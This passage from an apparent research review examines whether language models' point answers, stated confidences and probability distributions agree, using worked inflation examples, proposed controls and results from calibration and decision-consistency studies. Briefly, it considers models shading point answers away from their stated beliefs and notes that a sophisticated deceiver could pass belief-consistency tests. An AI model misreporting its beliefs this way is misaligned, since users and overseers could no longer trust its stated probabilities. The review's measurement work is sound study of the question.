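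A valid distribution may still be uninformative. In a pilot for *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark about simulated worlds, ten people divided probability among five ranges for each of 24 questions. Their combined forecasts had an average penalty of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 for giving every range the same probability. If a model's histograms are no better than an even spread on questions with known answers, a mismatch is weak evidence about its point answers.

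### Locating the point answer

Suppose that a model gives 2.4% as its point answer for next year's inflation and is 80% confident that this is within half a percentage point of the truth. In a separate conversation, it states this distribution:

| Inflation next year | Stated probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% to 3% | 35% | 45% |
| 3% to 4% | 35% | 80% |
| 4% to 5% | 15% | 95% |
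| 5% to 6% | 5% | 100% |

The bounds method gives this lowest possible mean:

0.10 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.7.

The highest possible mean is one percentage point higher, 3.7%. The cumulative probability passes 50% between 3% and 4%, so the median is in that range. The point answer of 2.4% can't be the mean or the median, but it can be the mode, because the ranges from 2% to 3% and from 3% to 4% tie for most probable.

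The verdict therefore depends on the directive. If the examiner asked for the median, 2.4% is incoherent with the histogram. If the examiner asked only for a forecast, 2.4% passes the minimum test, because the model may have reported the most likely value.

If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the probability below 2.4% is 10% plus four tenths of 35%, or 24%. The answer is therefore at the 24th percentile, and the median is about 3.14%.

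Under linear loss, which Piskorz and colleagues call the *pinball loss*, 2.4% is the best answer for a user who considers over-prediction about 3.2 times (76/24) as bad as under-prediction. This ratio assumes that the probability between 2% and 3% is spread evenly. Depending on where that probability lies, 2.4% could be anywhere from the 10th to the 45th percentile, and the ratio could be from 9 to 1.2.

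### Comparing the confidence

The confidence of 80% applies to the interval from 1.9% to 2.9%. With an even spread, this interval includes a tenth of the first range and nine tenths of the second:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 35% = 32.5%.

Even if all the probability in both ranges fell inside the interval, the total would be only 45%. The stated confidence is therefore at least 35 percentage points too high for the histogram, regardless of how the probability is spread within the ranges or how much different errors matter to the user. No other point answer would have justified that confidence, because an interval one point wide can cover parts of at most two neighbouring ranges, and no two neighbouring ranges hold more than 70% of this distribution.

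To combine such gaps over many questions, an examiner needs a common scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* offers one for yes-or-no forecasts, based on guaranteed betting profit, like the measure that Andrews and Sarkar use. Its formula for an event and its opposite also works for two probabilities of the same event, p and q:

score = −2 × log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

The score is zero when p and q are equal. The researchers count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, roughly the score for 50% and 60%. Using the score to compare a confidence with a histogram is an adaptation of their method. In the example, the score for 80% and the most generous figure of 45% is 0.14, about 14 times the threshold. The formula is stricter near certainty, where small differences in probability mean very different odds. The score for 95% and 99% is 0.016, higher than for 50% and 60%.

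### Looking for a pattern across questions

A single mismatch could be a slip, so the main evidence is the pattern across many questions. The examiner should decide which direction is favourable for each question before collecting any answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to interpret whichever direction appears as favourable. Suppose 40 of 200 point answers fall outside the bounds and 30 of those are too favourable. If both directions were equally likely and the questions were independent, the probability of at least 30 of the 40 being too favourable would be about 0.1%. Forecasts of inflation in ten neighbouring countries are not independent, so they should count as closer to one question than to ten.

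The point answer's percentile within the stated distribution is also useful, because it has no units and can be calculated for every question, including the ones that pass. Percentiles that cluster well away from 50 suggest that the model's point answers are consistently above or below the medians of its stated distributions.

The last test is whether the gap grows with the spread, as it should if the model shifts its answers because one kind of error is worse than the other. Clements tested this on forecasters by regressing the gap on the standard deviation of their histograms. The same regression can give a false result for a model if the questions involve different units. Film revenues in millions of dollars have larger standard deviations and larger gaps than inflation rates because the numbers are larger.

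The examiner should therefore compare forecasts of one quantity. This is easier with a model than with a panel of economists, because the examiner can deliberately change the model's uncertainty by asking about inflation one, two and five years ahead, or by varying how much information the prompt provides. In the worked example, the gap between the point answer and the histogram mean is 0.8 points, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. Under the conditions that Patton and Timmermann set out, a model with a fixed asymmetric loss should show a gap of about 1.6 points when its standard deviation doubles. If the gap stays at 0.8, a fixed asymmetric loss is a less plausible explanation.

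### Controls

The simplest control is to ask the same question in several ways and check that the gap between the stated answer and the stated distribution remains. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* includes a test in which two versions of a question should receive the same probability. Kim and Kang found that the instruction in the prompt affected their comparison of confidence measures much more than the position of the answer did, so the examiner should vary the wording of the instructions as much as that of the question.

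Order can affect the model's answers, so the examiner can request the distribution before the point answer, list the histogram's ranges from high to low, or shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question. When both requests are made in a single conversation, reversing them shows which report the model adjusts to fit the other. If the point answer is 2.4% when it comes first but 3.1% when it follows the histogram, the model can find the centre of its distribution but doesn't do so unprompted.

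An apparent bias towards good news may be a bias towards high or low numbers. Renda and colleagues found that in every model family they tested, the true value fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distribution more than a quarter of the time, so the distributions tended to be too high. If a model's point answers don't have the same bias, they will look low compared with its histograms. This would look like optimism about inflation but pessimism about growth.

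The examiner can distinguish a lean towards good news from a lean towards low numbers by asking the same question in opposite terms, such as the share of flights that will arrive on time and the share that will arrive late. If the medians of the model's histograms are 80% on time and 20% late, a model that leans towards good news might answer 85% and 15%, while one that leans towards low numbers might answer 75% and 15%. The examiner can also ask about quantities that are neither good nor bad news, such as the city latitudes that Kumaran and colleagues used. If the gap between the stated answer and the median is as large for latitudes as for inflation, a lean towards good news is unlikely to be the cause.

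The last control is to state the costs of error in the prompt. If the model's histogram is the one in the worked example, with an even spread inside each range, its point answers should change as follows:

| Costs stated in the prompt | Best percentile | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over-prediction is three times as bad | 25th | 2.4% |
| Both errors are equally bad | 50th | 3.1% |
| Under-prediction is three times as bad | 75th | 3.9% |

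The histogram should stay the same in all three cases, because the costs affect which answer is best, not what inflation will be. If the histogram shifts with the point answer, the examiner can no longer treat it as a fixed reference.

A model may also ignore the penalties for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an experiment where models could decline to answer and faced a stated penalty of 0 to 100 for wrong answers. Raising the penalty hardly changed how often they declined. If a model's point answer stays at 2.4% whatever penalties are in the prompt, it would be hard to argue that the answer was chosen to suit penalties the user never mentioned.

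## How far models' answers, confidences and distributions agree

Studies of language models either compare two of the three reports (answer, confidence and distribution) or score each one separately against the truth. Verbalized confidence agrees least with the other reports, especially in small models, which state much more confidence than their other outputs support. Few studies include current models, but the mismatches are generally smaller in those that do.

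### Answers and confidence

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy and with their token probabilities on the same questions. Its main results come from five open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics card. They answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, and gave their confidence in a follow-up call. The table shows the *calibration error* of each measure, which is the average gap between the probability and the share of answers that were right:

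| Model | Accuracy | Error of token probability | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |

The models were wrong at least 70% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged between about 85% and 98%. That was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The conflict is clearest in Llama 3.2 3B, where the token probability of the chosen letter was a fairly good guide to accuracy but the stated confidence was useless.

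When the researchers reworded the confidence question to ask for a percentage, each model still erred in the same direction as before. The token-probability results are less robust, because their calibration error changed by 15 points on average depending on how the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the option letters.

On four easier tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, and sometimes better. This may reflect the questions more than the models' ability to assess their own answers, because a model that gives 90% confidence on every question will look well calibrated on any test where it gets 90% right.

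Models aren't always overconfident. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash reported too little confidence when asked afterwards. The 60-point gaps come from small models answering questions that were too hard for them, and shouldn't be taken as typical of current systems.

### Confidence in competing answers

A distribution divides its probability among rival answers, so a confidence that agrees with it must change when the answer changes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) by applying ten ways of estimating confidence, including verbalized confidence, to 11 models on open-ended factual questions. The models were mostly from 2024 and ranged from 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 123 billion or more. Most methods gave similar values when the prompt or the answer was reworded without changing its meaning,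 but they also distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings.

The usual scores can be good even when a model's confidence doesn't depend on its answer. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that based confidence only on how hard each question was, so it gave the right answer and every wrong answer to a question the same confidence. Its calibration error was still only 1 point, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones across questions with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

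Their finding that confidence is robust to rewording is compatible with the shifts of 4 to 8 points that Meyer and colleagues measured. The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation, so confidences with an average standard deviation of 5 points still score 0.95. Variation of that size is acceptable for many purposes, but it could hide a small incoherence or create one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested rival answers more directly. They asked six open models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, for their confidence in each of an exam question's four options separately. When the option appeared as the model's own reply, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When it appeared in the user's message, the totals were between 135% and 243%.

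The average differences in the paper imply that the highest total in each range came from percentages the models stated. Those percentages therefore averaged about 79% per option when the answer was the model's own and 61% when it was the user's. Only one option in four was right, so both averages are far too high. The plots also show little difference between confidence in correct and incorrect options, which is roughly what we would expect if a model's confidence depended on the question but not on the answer.

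The researchers interpret the difference between the two versions as a kind of self-trust, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. A tendency to flatter users would have had the opposite effect. The difference also appeared on questions without listed options, where stated percentages differed by an average of 10 points on school mathematics problems, 8 on questions about common misconceptions, and 17 on an open-ended version of the exam.

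Confidences that total more than 100% across different answers are not necessarily incoherent if the model was told each time that the answer was its own. Suppose a model gets 80% of such questions right and can estimate this accuracy. If it is told in one conversation that it answered A and in another that it answered B, it might reasonably give each answer an 80% chance of being correct. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because each depends on a different claim about what the model answered. This is a weak defence, since the model can also use the question itself to assess each option, but confidence in "your answer" still measures something slightly different from a distribution over the answers.

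Any valid distribution over four options averages 25% per option. Stated confidence exceeds this by about 54 points when the answer is presented as the model's own and by 36 points when it is presented as the user's. About a third of the apparent mismatch disappears when the answer is attributed to the user. An examiner who used only the wording that presents the answer as the model's own would attribute the whole mismatch to the model's probabilities.

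The size of the effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 32 for the largest Gemma 3, but only 1.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so larger models are not always less affected. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the paper reports the differences between the two versions but not the totals, so it is unknown whether either total was near 100%. The difference of 11 points per option implies that GPT-5.2's four confidences added up to about 45 points more when the answers appeared as its own.

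### Confidence and stated distributions

The best evidence on how confidence compares with a proper distribution comes from *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, which requested both on the same test questions in separate prompts. It scores each against the truth and not against the other, but the scores still reveal a good deal about how far apart they were. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level. The table applies this to the paper's results on three hard multiple-choice exams, two of them medical:

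| Model | Error, single confidence | Error, distribution | Implied average, single confidence | Implied average, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42.5 points | 20.2 points | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.3 points | 17.1 points | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 points | 13.6 points | 98% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.1 points | 14.3 points | 90% | 80% |

These models were overconfident throughout, but they gave their preferred answers 10 to 21 points less probability in a distribution than in a single confidence score. Accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, so a change in answer quality can't explain the gap. At least one of the two reports must be miscalibrated, by the argument from averages in the first section. The outcomes show that both were, and that the single confidence score was worse.

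The distributions also separated right answers from wrong ones better than single confidences did. On the same exams, GPT-4.1's score on this measure rose from 0.65 with a single confidence to 0.76 with a distribution. A third format, in which the model gives two guesses with a probability for each, fell between the other two on calibration for all four models.

Part of the difference between the formats remained after training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve both accuracy and calibration in three small models. After training, Qwen3 4B's calibration error on the exams was 32 points with a single confidence and 18 with a distribution. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two errors were almost equal on the exams, at 31 and 29 points, but still differed on open-ended questions, at 30 and 9 points.

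Clements found that professional forecasters' histograms were usually less accurate than their direct predictions. The pattern is reversed in these models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. When a model's stated confidence disagrees with its distribution, the confidence is more likely to be the inaccurate one.

### Numerical answers and intervals

Researchers studying numerical questions have mostly tested whether models' intervals contain the true value. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* comes closest to comparing a stated number with a stated distribution, because models had to give a value and a 95% interval in the same reply. The researchers asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. These three were leading models at the start of 2026, but their developers have since released stronger ones.

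The 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, coverage of 42.6% means its intervals are about three and a half times too narrow. Letting the models reason for longer widened the intervals relative to the values but did not significantly improve coverage.

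The paper doesn't report where each value fell within its interval, although the replies contain this information. A value near the top of the interval would suggest a skewed distribution or a point answer that leans high. The researchers' correction for overconfidence removes this detail because it replaces the interval with one centred on the value, extending a multiple of the original width to each side. The multiple was typically between 2 and 5, so the new intervals were about 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals.

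Even if every value had been in the middle of its interval, this would have shown little about the models' honesty or accuracy, because each model wrote all three numbers together and could easily make them fit. On questions about American health, the models' median answer was 18% when the median truth was 40%. An interval a few points wide around 18% would agree with that answer and still be far below the true figure.

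Epstein and colleagues found a similar shortfall on rough-estimate questions, where the answer is a power of ten. Intervals meant to contain the truth 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. The main models were small, older commercial ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the prompt in the paper, models give only an interval, so there is no separate point answer to compare with it.

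Their experiment does, however, compare two kinds of interval from the same model. For GPT-4o mini, they also built intervals from the token probabilities of the possible exponents:

| Requested level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage of token-probability intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated intervals evidently left out values to which the network assigned appreciable probability. The method may explain part of the difference, because a token-probability interval runs from the lowest selected exponent to the highest and includes any gaps between them.

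Coverage hardly rises with the requested confidence level. Epstein and colleagues suggest this is because the model works from only a slice of its full distribution in each call, and the slice's position varies at random. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a "99.8% interval" can't contain the truth much more than 65% of the time.

If this is right, separate calls could produce incoherent reports without any bias. One call might use the lowest 65% of the distribution and another the highest 65%. The median of the lower slice is at the 32.5th percentile of the full distribution and the upper slice starts at the 35th, so a point answer from the first call could lie outside the distribution stated in the second. These mismatches would be as likely to be too high as too low, so they would cancel out over many repetitions, unlike the economists' mismatches.

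Renda and colleagues collected full distributions, but the "point estimate" they scored was the mean of the model's own distribution, so the two could not disagree. The version of their prompt that asks for quantiles also rules out a mismatch, because it defines the 50th percentile as the model's "best estimate". Their results concern accuracy instead. Estimates from models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini were typically about as good as an average of five data points, and the width of a distribution was an unreliable guide to how wrong it was.

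None of these studies compares a model's point prediction with a full distribution that it states separately, and such a comparison may not exist yet. It is therefore unknown whether language models show the pattern that economists found most striking, a consistent lean towards good news in point predictions.

### Single probabilities and weighted estimates

Two studies from late 2026, both by the same researcher, come closer to the economists' comparison, though with probabilities in place of quantities. They ask a model for the probability of a statement in one call, and in another call for five estimates of that probability, each with a weight. An example appears in Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The question describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to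 a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is

0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%,

which is almost exactly the direct answer.

A good point answer for a numerical quantity might be the mean, median or mode, but there is less choice when the model estimates the probability of a statement. If each weight is the model's probability that an estimate is right, the probability of the statement has to be the weighted mean of the estimates. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of landing heads, the chance of heads is 50%. A direct answer that differs from the weighted mean is incoherent, provided the model's weights are probabilities of this kind.

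Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, applied the two formats to everyday scenes. Each question describes a scene and asks how likely a statement about it is, before and after the model receives a further sentence. Human annotators had marked each sentence as making the statement more or less likely. If people are carrying umbrellas on wet ground, for instance, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby would make rain less likely. Jhang measured how far the probability moved in the marked direction. The table shows the results for seven setups, with 120 scenes for most and 240 for the two smallest models:

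| Model | Movement of direct answer | Weighted mean compared with direct | Top-weighted estimate compared with direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 points | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 points | −7.9 | −4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 points | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 points | −2.5 | −1.2 |
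| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 points | −3.7 | −2.4 |

The two small models' reports changed very differently in response to the same evidence. OLMo-2's weighted mean moved only about a third as far as its direct answer. In the recent commercial models, the difference was under 4 points, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was too small to distinguish from zero. These are averages, so larger mismatches on individual questions could cancel out.

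In five of the seven setups, the estimate with the highest weight was closer to the direct answer than the weighted mean was. Some economists may similarly report the most likely outcome rather than the average one. But Jhang made this comparison only after seeing the main results, and for the commercial models the differences were about a point.

The direct answers were also more extreme than the weighted means. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 25% of direct answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, compared with 14% of weighted means. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 30% and 4%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because if a model's best estimate is 99%, its other estimates can fall much further below that than above it, so averaging them lowers the figure. Requiring five estimates may also create a spread that the model would not otherwise have expressed.

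Random variation accounts for much of the remaining disagreement in small models. When Jhang repeated a direct question, the answer changed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2, but by only 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A 5-point gap on a single question therefore means almost nothing for Qwen3 8B or OLMo-2. OLMo-2 also often failed to follow the format, and fewer than 30% of its replies gave weights that added up to roughly 1.

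Some evidence suggests that the spread of the five estimates reflects uncertainty in larger models. Uncertainty should shrink with good information and shrink less with hearsay. GPT-6.1 Sol's spread narrowed by 18% after it received a further sentence stated as fact. When the same sentence began with "Someone said that", the spread was 9% wider than in the factual version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern, but the two smallest models did not. The changes are small, less than 2 points of spread, and this analysis too came after the main results.

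### Whether asking for a distribution helps

The scenes in *Hearsay or Fact?* have no known true probabilities, so they can't show whether to trust a distribution or a direct answer when the two disagree. Fewer extreme answers might mean better judgement or just vaguer answers. Jhang's other study uses tasks where error can be measured, and its results are much less favourable to multiple estimates.

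That study fixed 45 tests in advance, spread over five setups and four kinds of judgement bias. Only 11 of them kept a clear direction after adjustments for missing data, and only one effect, a harmful one, was larger than the threshold Jhang had set for practical importance. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. The model's average error was 10.7 points larger when it gave five weighted estimates than when it answered directly. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4.2 points with the weighted estimates.

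Results from the remaining tasks were also mixed. On probability problems with an exact solution, direct answers were nearly perfect, and the five-estimate format added about 1 point of error for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3 8B. Under the five-estimate format, irrelevant numbers in the prompt influenced Qwen3 8B much less but influenced gpt-oss-120b more.

In a follow-up experiment, Jhang tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Once the model had given weights, using them instead of taking a simple average made almost no difference. Having to give weights seems to have changed the model's estimates, much as histograms with more ranges seem to have made the economists' task harder.

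Jhang's result looks inconsistent with *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, where distributions roughly halved the calibration error, but the difference in tasks probably explains this. The earlier paper measures confidence in answers to hard questions, where models start out far too confident and almost any format that makes them consider alternatives will help. Jhang's probability problems have exact solutions that models already find, so a more complicated format can only introduce mistakes. Jhang points out a similar case in the earlier paper, where Qwen3 4B was worse calibrated on olympiad mathematics when it gave a distribution than when it gave a single confidence.

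The distribution was usually the better report of a model's confidence in its answers to difficult exam questions. But the single answer may be more reliable for a probability that the model can work out directly, so an examiner can't assume that the distribution is better.

### Related questions and forecast accuracy

Researchers have tested coherence much more thoroughly across related questions than across different reports on one question. Jhang summarises a 2024 study by Zhu and Griffiths, which found that language models gave probabilities that violated basic identities of probability theory, though larger models did so less. He also cites a 2026 study that found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's.

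Jhang's own tests include the best-known example, in which people often say that a description fits "a bank clerk and an activist" better than "a bank clerk", although the first can't be more probable than the second. When Jhang asked about such statements in separate calls, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort version of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the combined statement the lower probability on average.

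In the four commercial setups, asking about the simple and combined statements in separate calls rather than in one still raised the combined statement's probability by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to the simple statement's. Putting related questions in one call lets a model use the constraint that links them to keep its answers consistent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* is the largest test of whether coherence correlates with accuracy. It checks 2024 models' forecasts of real events against ten logical rules. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1. One rule concerns conditional probabilities. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of being nominated, and a 40% chance of winning the election if nominated, it must give the candidate a 20% chance of being nominated and winning.

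The researchers generated groups of questions linked by these rules and compared the size of the violations with the models' accuracy on about 1,200 questions with known outcomes. For some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, the correlation between coherence and accuracy across forecasters was above 0.9. Violations of other rules were only weakly related to accuracy. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

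Like the correlation Andrews and Sarkar found for stock returns, this may only mean that more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting. An experiment in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* supports this reading. The researchers built a forecaster that generates related questions, finds contradictions in a model's answers and adjusts the probabilities to remove them. Its forecasts were more coherent on the rules it was designed to satisfy, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate.

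Coherence therefore seems to be a sign of good forecasting more than a way to improve it. It can still help rank models before outcomes are known, and the researchers have released 3,000 checks for this purpose, covering forecasts of events up to 2028.

It is uncertain whether agreement among a point answer, a confidence and a distribution would be as informative. The human evidence is encouraging, since economists whose two reports disagreed tended to have less accurate histograms. But the same models got very different results under different logical rules, so a strong correlation for one kind of coherence may not hold for another.

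## Whether a stated probability measures what a model acts on

A mismatch between a model's point answer and its stated distribution can expose a shaded answer only if the distribution reflects something that guides the model's behaviour. Suppose a model predicts 2% inflation but gives a histogram centred on 3%. If it also advises a user to pay for protection against 3% inflation, the histogram seems closer to what the model acts on, and the 2% answer needs explaining. If the histogram is unrelated to anything else the model does, the mismatch shows only that the model wrote two inconsistent pieces of text.

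Researchers have tested whether models act on the probabilities they state by comparing those probabilities with the models' bets, diagnoses, searches and refusals to answer. The results conflict, but in the best recent models, stated probabilities predict decisions well when the question has a yes-or-no answer.

### Early work on revealed beliefs

An early comparison, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024), used token probabilities instead of decisions. The researchers gave open models multiple-choice questions about dice and coins, and the larger models almost always gave the right probability for one face of a fair die. The researchers then had the models continue a text ending "The die lands on face", and called the probabilities of the possible next numbers the model's *revealed belief*. These probabilities were far from equal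 and usually favoured face 1.

The revealed beliefs were sometimes more accurate than the stated answers. When told in the prompt that the roll was even, the models gave odd faces almost no probability as continuations, but they often got the multiple-choice question wrong.

However, continuing a sentence isn't a decision. A model may write "1" because such texts often continue that way, and still refuse to bet on 1 at poor odds. Later studies had models make decisions.

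### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* reports three experiments in which seven models often acted against their own confidence. The strongest models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. In the first experiment, the models gave probabilities for real future events, then saw the odds on a prediction market and were told to bet up to $100 in line with their beliefs.

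A bettor should buy whichever side the market has underpriced. If a model puts an event at 70% and the market puts it at 80%, the model should bet against the event, even though its own forecast makes the event more likely than not. No model chose the right side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets.

The researchers first checked that the models could do the task by offering bets on a fair coin at market odds of 25% or 75%. Every model except Gemma 2 picked the right side each time. But a fair coin has no more probable outcome, so this check can't detect one likely mistake, backing the more probable outcome whatever the odds. Some of the contradictions may therefore reflect bad betting rather than a belief that differs from the stated one. The models also saw the market odds when they bet but not when they stated their probabilities,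 so trust in the market could justify smaller bets, though not bets on the opposite side.

The second experiment used trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII approved for Christians in 1592. The models first answered and gave their confidence. In a separate conversation, they could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct, but only if they were unsure. Models sometimes did not search even when their confidence was near zero. Low confidence was generally moderately correlated with searching, but for Mistral's verbalized confidence the correlation was about zero.

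In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should be more likely to change its answer when its confidence is low. Most models followed this pattern to some extent, but they also changed some high-confidence answers and kept some low-confidence ones. GPT-4o was among the most consistent models, while the two Gemini models were no more consistent than small open models. The experiment measured confidence with token probabilities and repeated sampling, so it doesn't directly test stated confidence.

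Across the experiments, the correlation between calibration and consistent behaviour averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task performance and consistency. The researchers suggest that their methods may not have measured the confidence the models act on, or that the models may have no stable confidence to measure. They think both are probably true to some degree.

### Ignoring the price of a mistake

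The experiment on penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* provides similar evidence from somewhat newer models. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a penalty of L points, and declining scored zero. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c − (1 − c) × L ≥ 0, so c ≥ L / (1 + L).

Answering requires 91% confidence with a penalty of 10, and 99% with a penalty of 100. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty.

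| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score | Score if the rule is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

The last column shows how each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the formula to its stated confidence. This would have avoided most of the losses, but the models answered nearly every question. Adding an instruction to base the decision on confidence made almost no difference. Even with the program, the models would have done no better than by declining every question, which would have scored zero.

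### Two conditions for a belief behind a decision

A model might fail to adjust to penalties because it has an unusual attitude to risk, not because it misreported its belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives two conditions that a stated probability must meet, whatever the model's preferences, if it is the belief behind a decision.

A stated probability measures what a model acts on only if it is *sufficient*, meaning that it contains everything the model's decisions reveal about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 40 and rules it out in 60. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 have the disease, the stated probability is calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But the diagnoses separate the ill from the healthy better than chance, so the model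 has used information that its stated probability leaves out.

The other condition is that the probability must *guide action*. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. Let d be the value of an action for an ill patient minus its value for a healthy one, and q(p) the chance that the model takes that action when it states probability p. Then for any p lower than p′,

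sum of q(p) × d ≤ sum of q(p′) × d,

where each sum runs over all the available actions. The test searches for any values of d that satisfy this, so the examiner doesn't need to know how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are all that anyone can test from reports, decisions and outcomes without assuming particular preferences. If both hold, the model behaves like some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that the model believes them, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet both conditions.

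The tests used four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and it stated its probability of the condition in a separate conversation.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though the violations were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On diabetes, the reduction was about 30% for Llama but less than 1% for the other three models. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were borderline, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

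Some of the failures may come from random variation rather than withheld knowledge. If a model's assessment of a patient varies from one conversation to the next, its decision reflects a second assessment of the same evidence. Two noisy assessments together predict illness better than one, even if the model reports each faithfully.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The overall probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for each possible value of another fact, such as whether the patient has a symptom, weighted by how likely each value is. The models broke this rule by considerably more than a statistical baseline did, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Checking whether a model's stated probabilities agree with each other is therefore a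 poor substitute for checking whether they agree with its decisions.

### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder have the best evidence that stated probabilities reflect what models act on. They ask whether a single hidden number, which they call a *latent belief*, can account for many different answers, instead of treating one report as the belief and testing it against one decision.

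They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each case had 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, a rating on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

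The statistical model assumes that each case has one latent belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the answers are otherwise independent. The stated probability varies randomly around z, which fixes the scale. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z,

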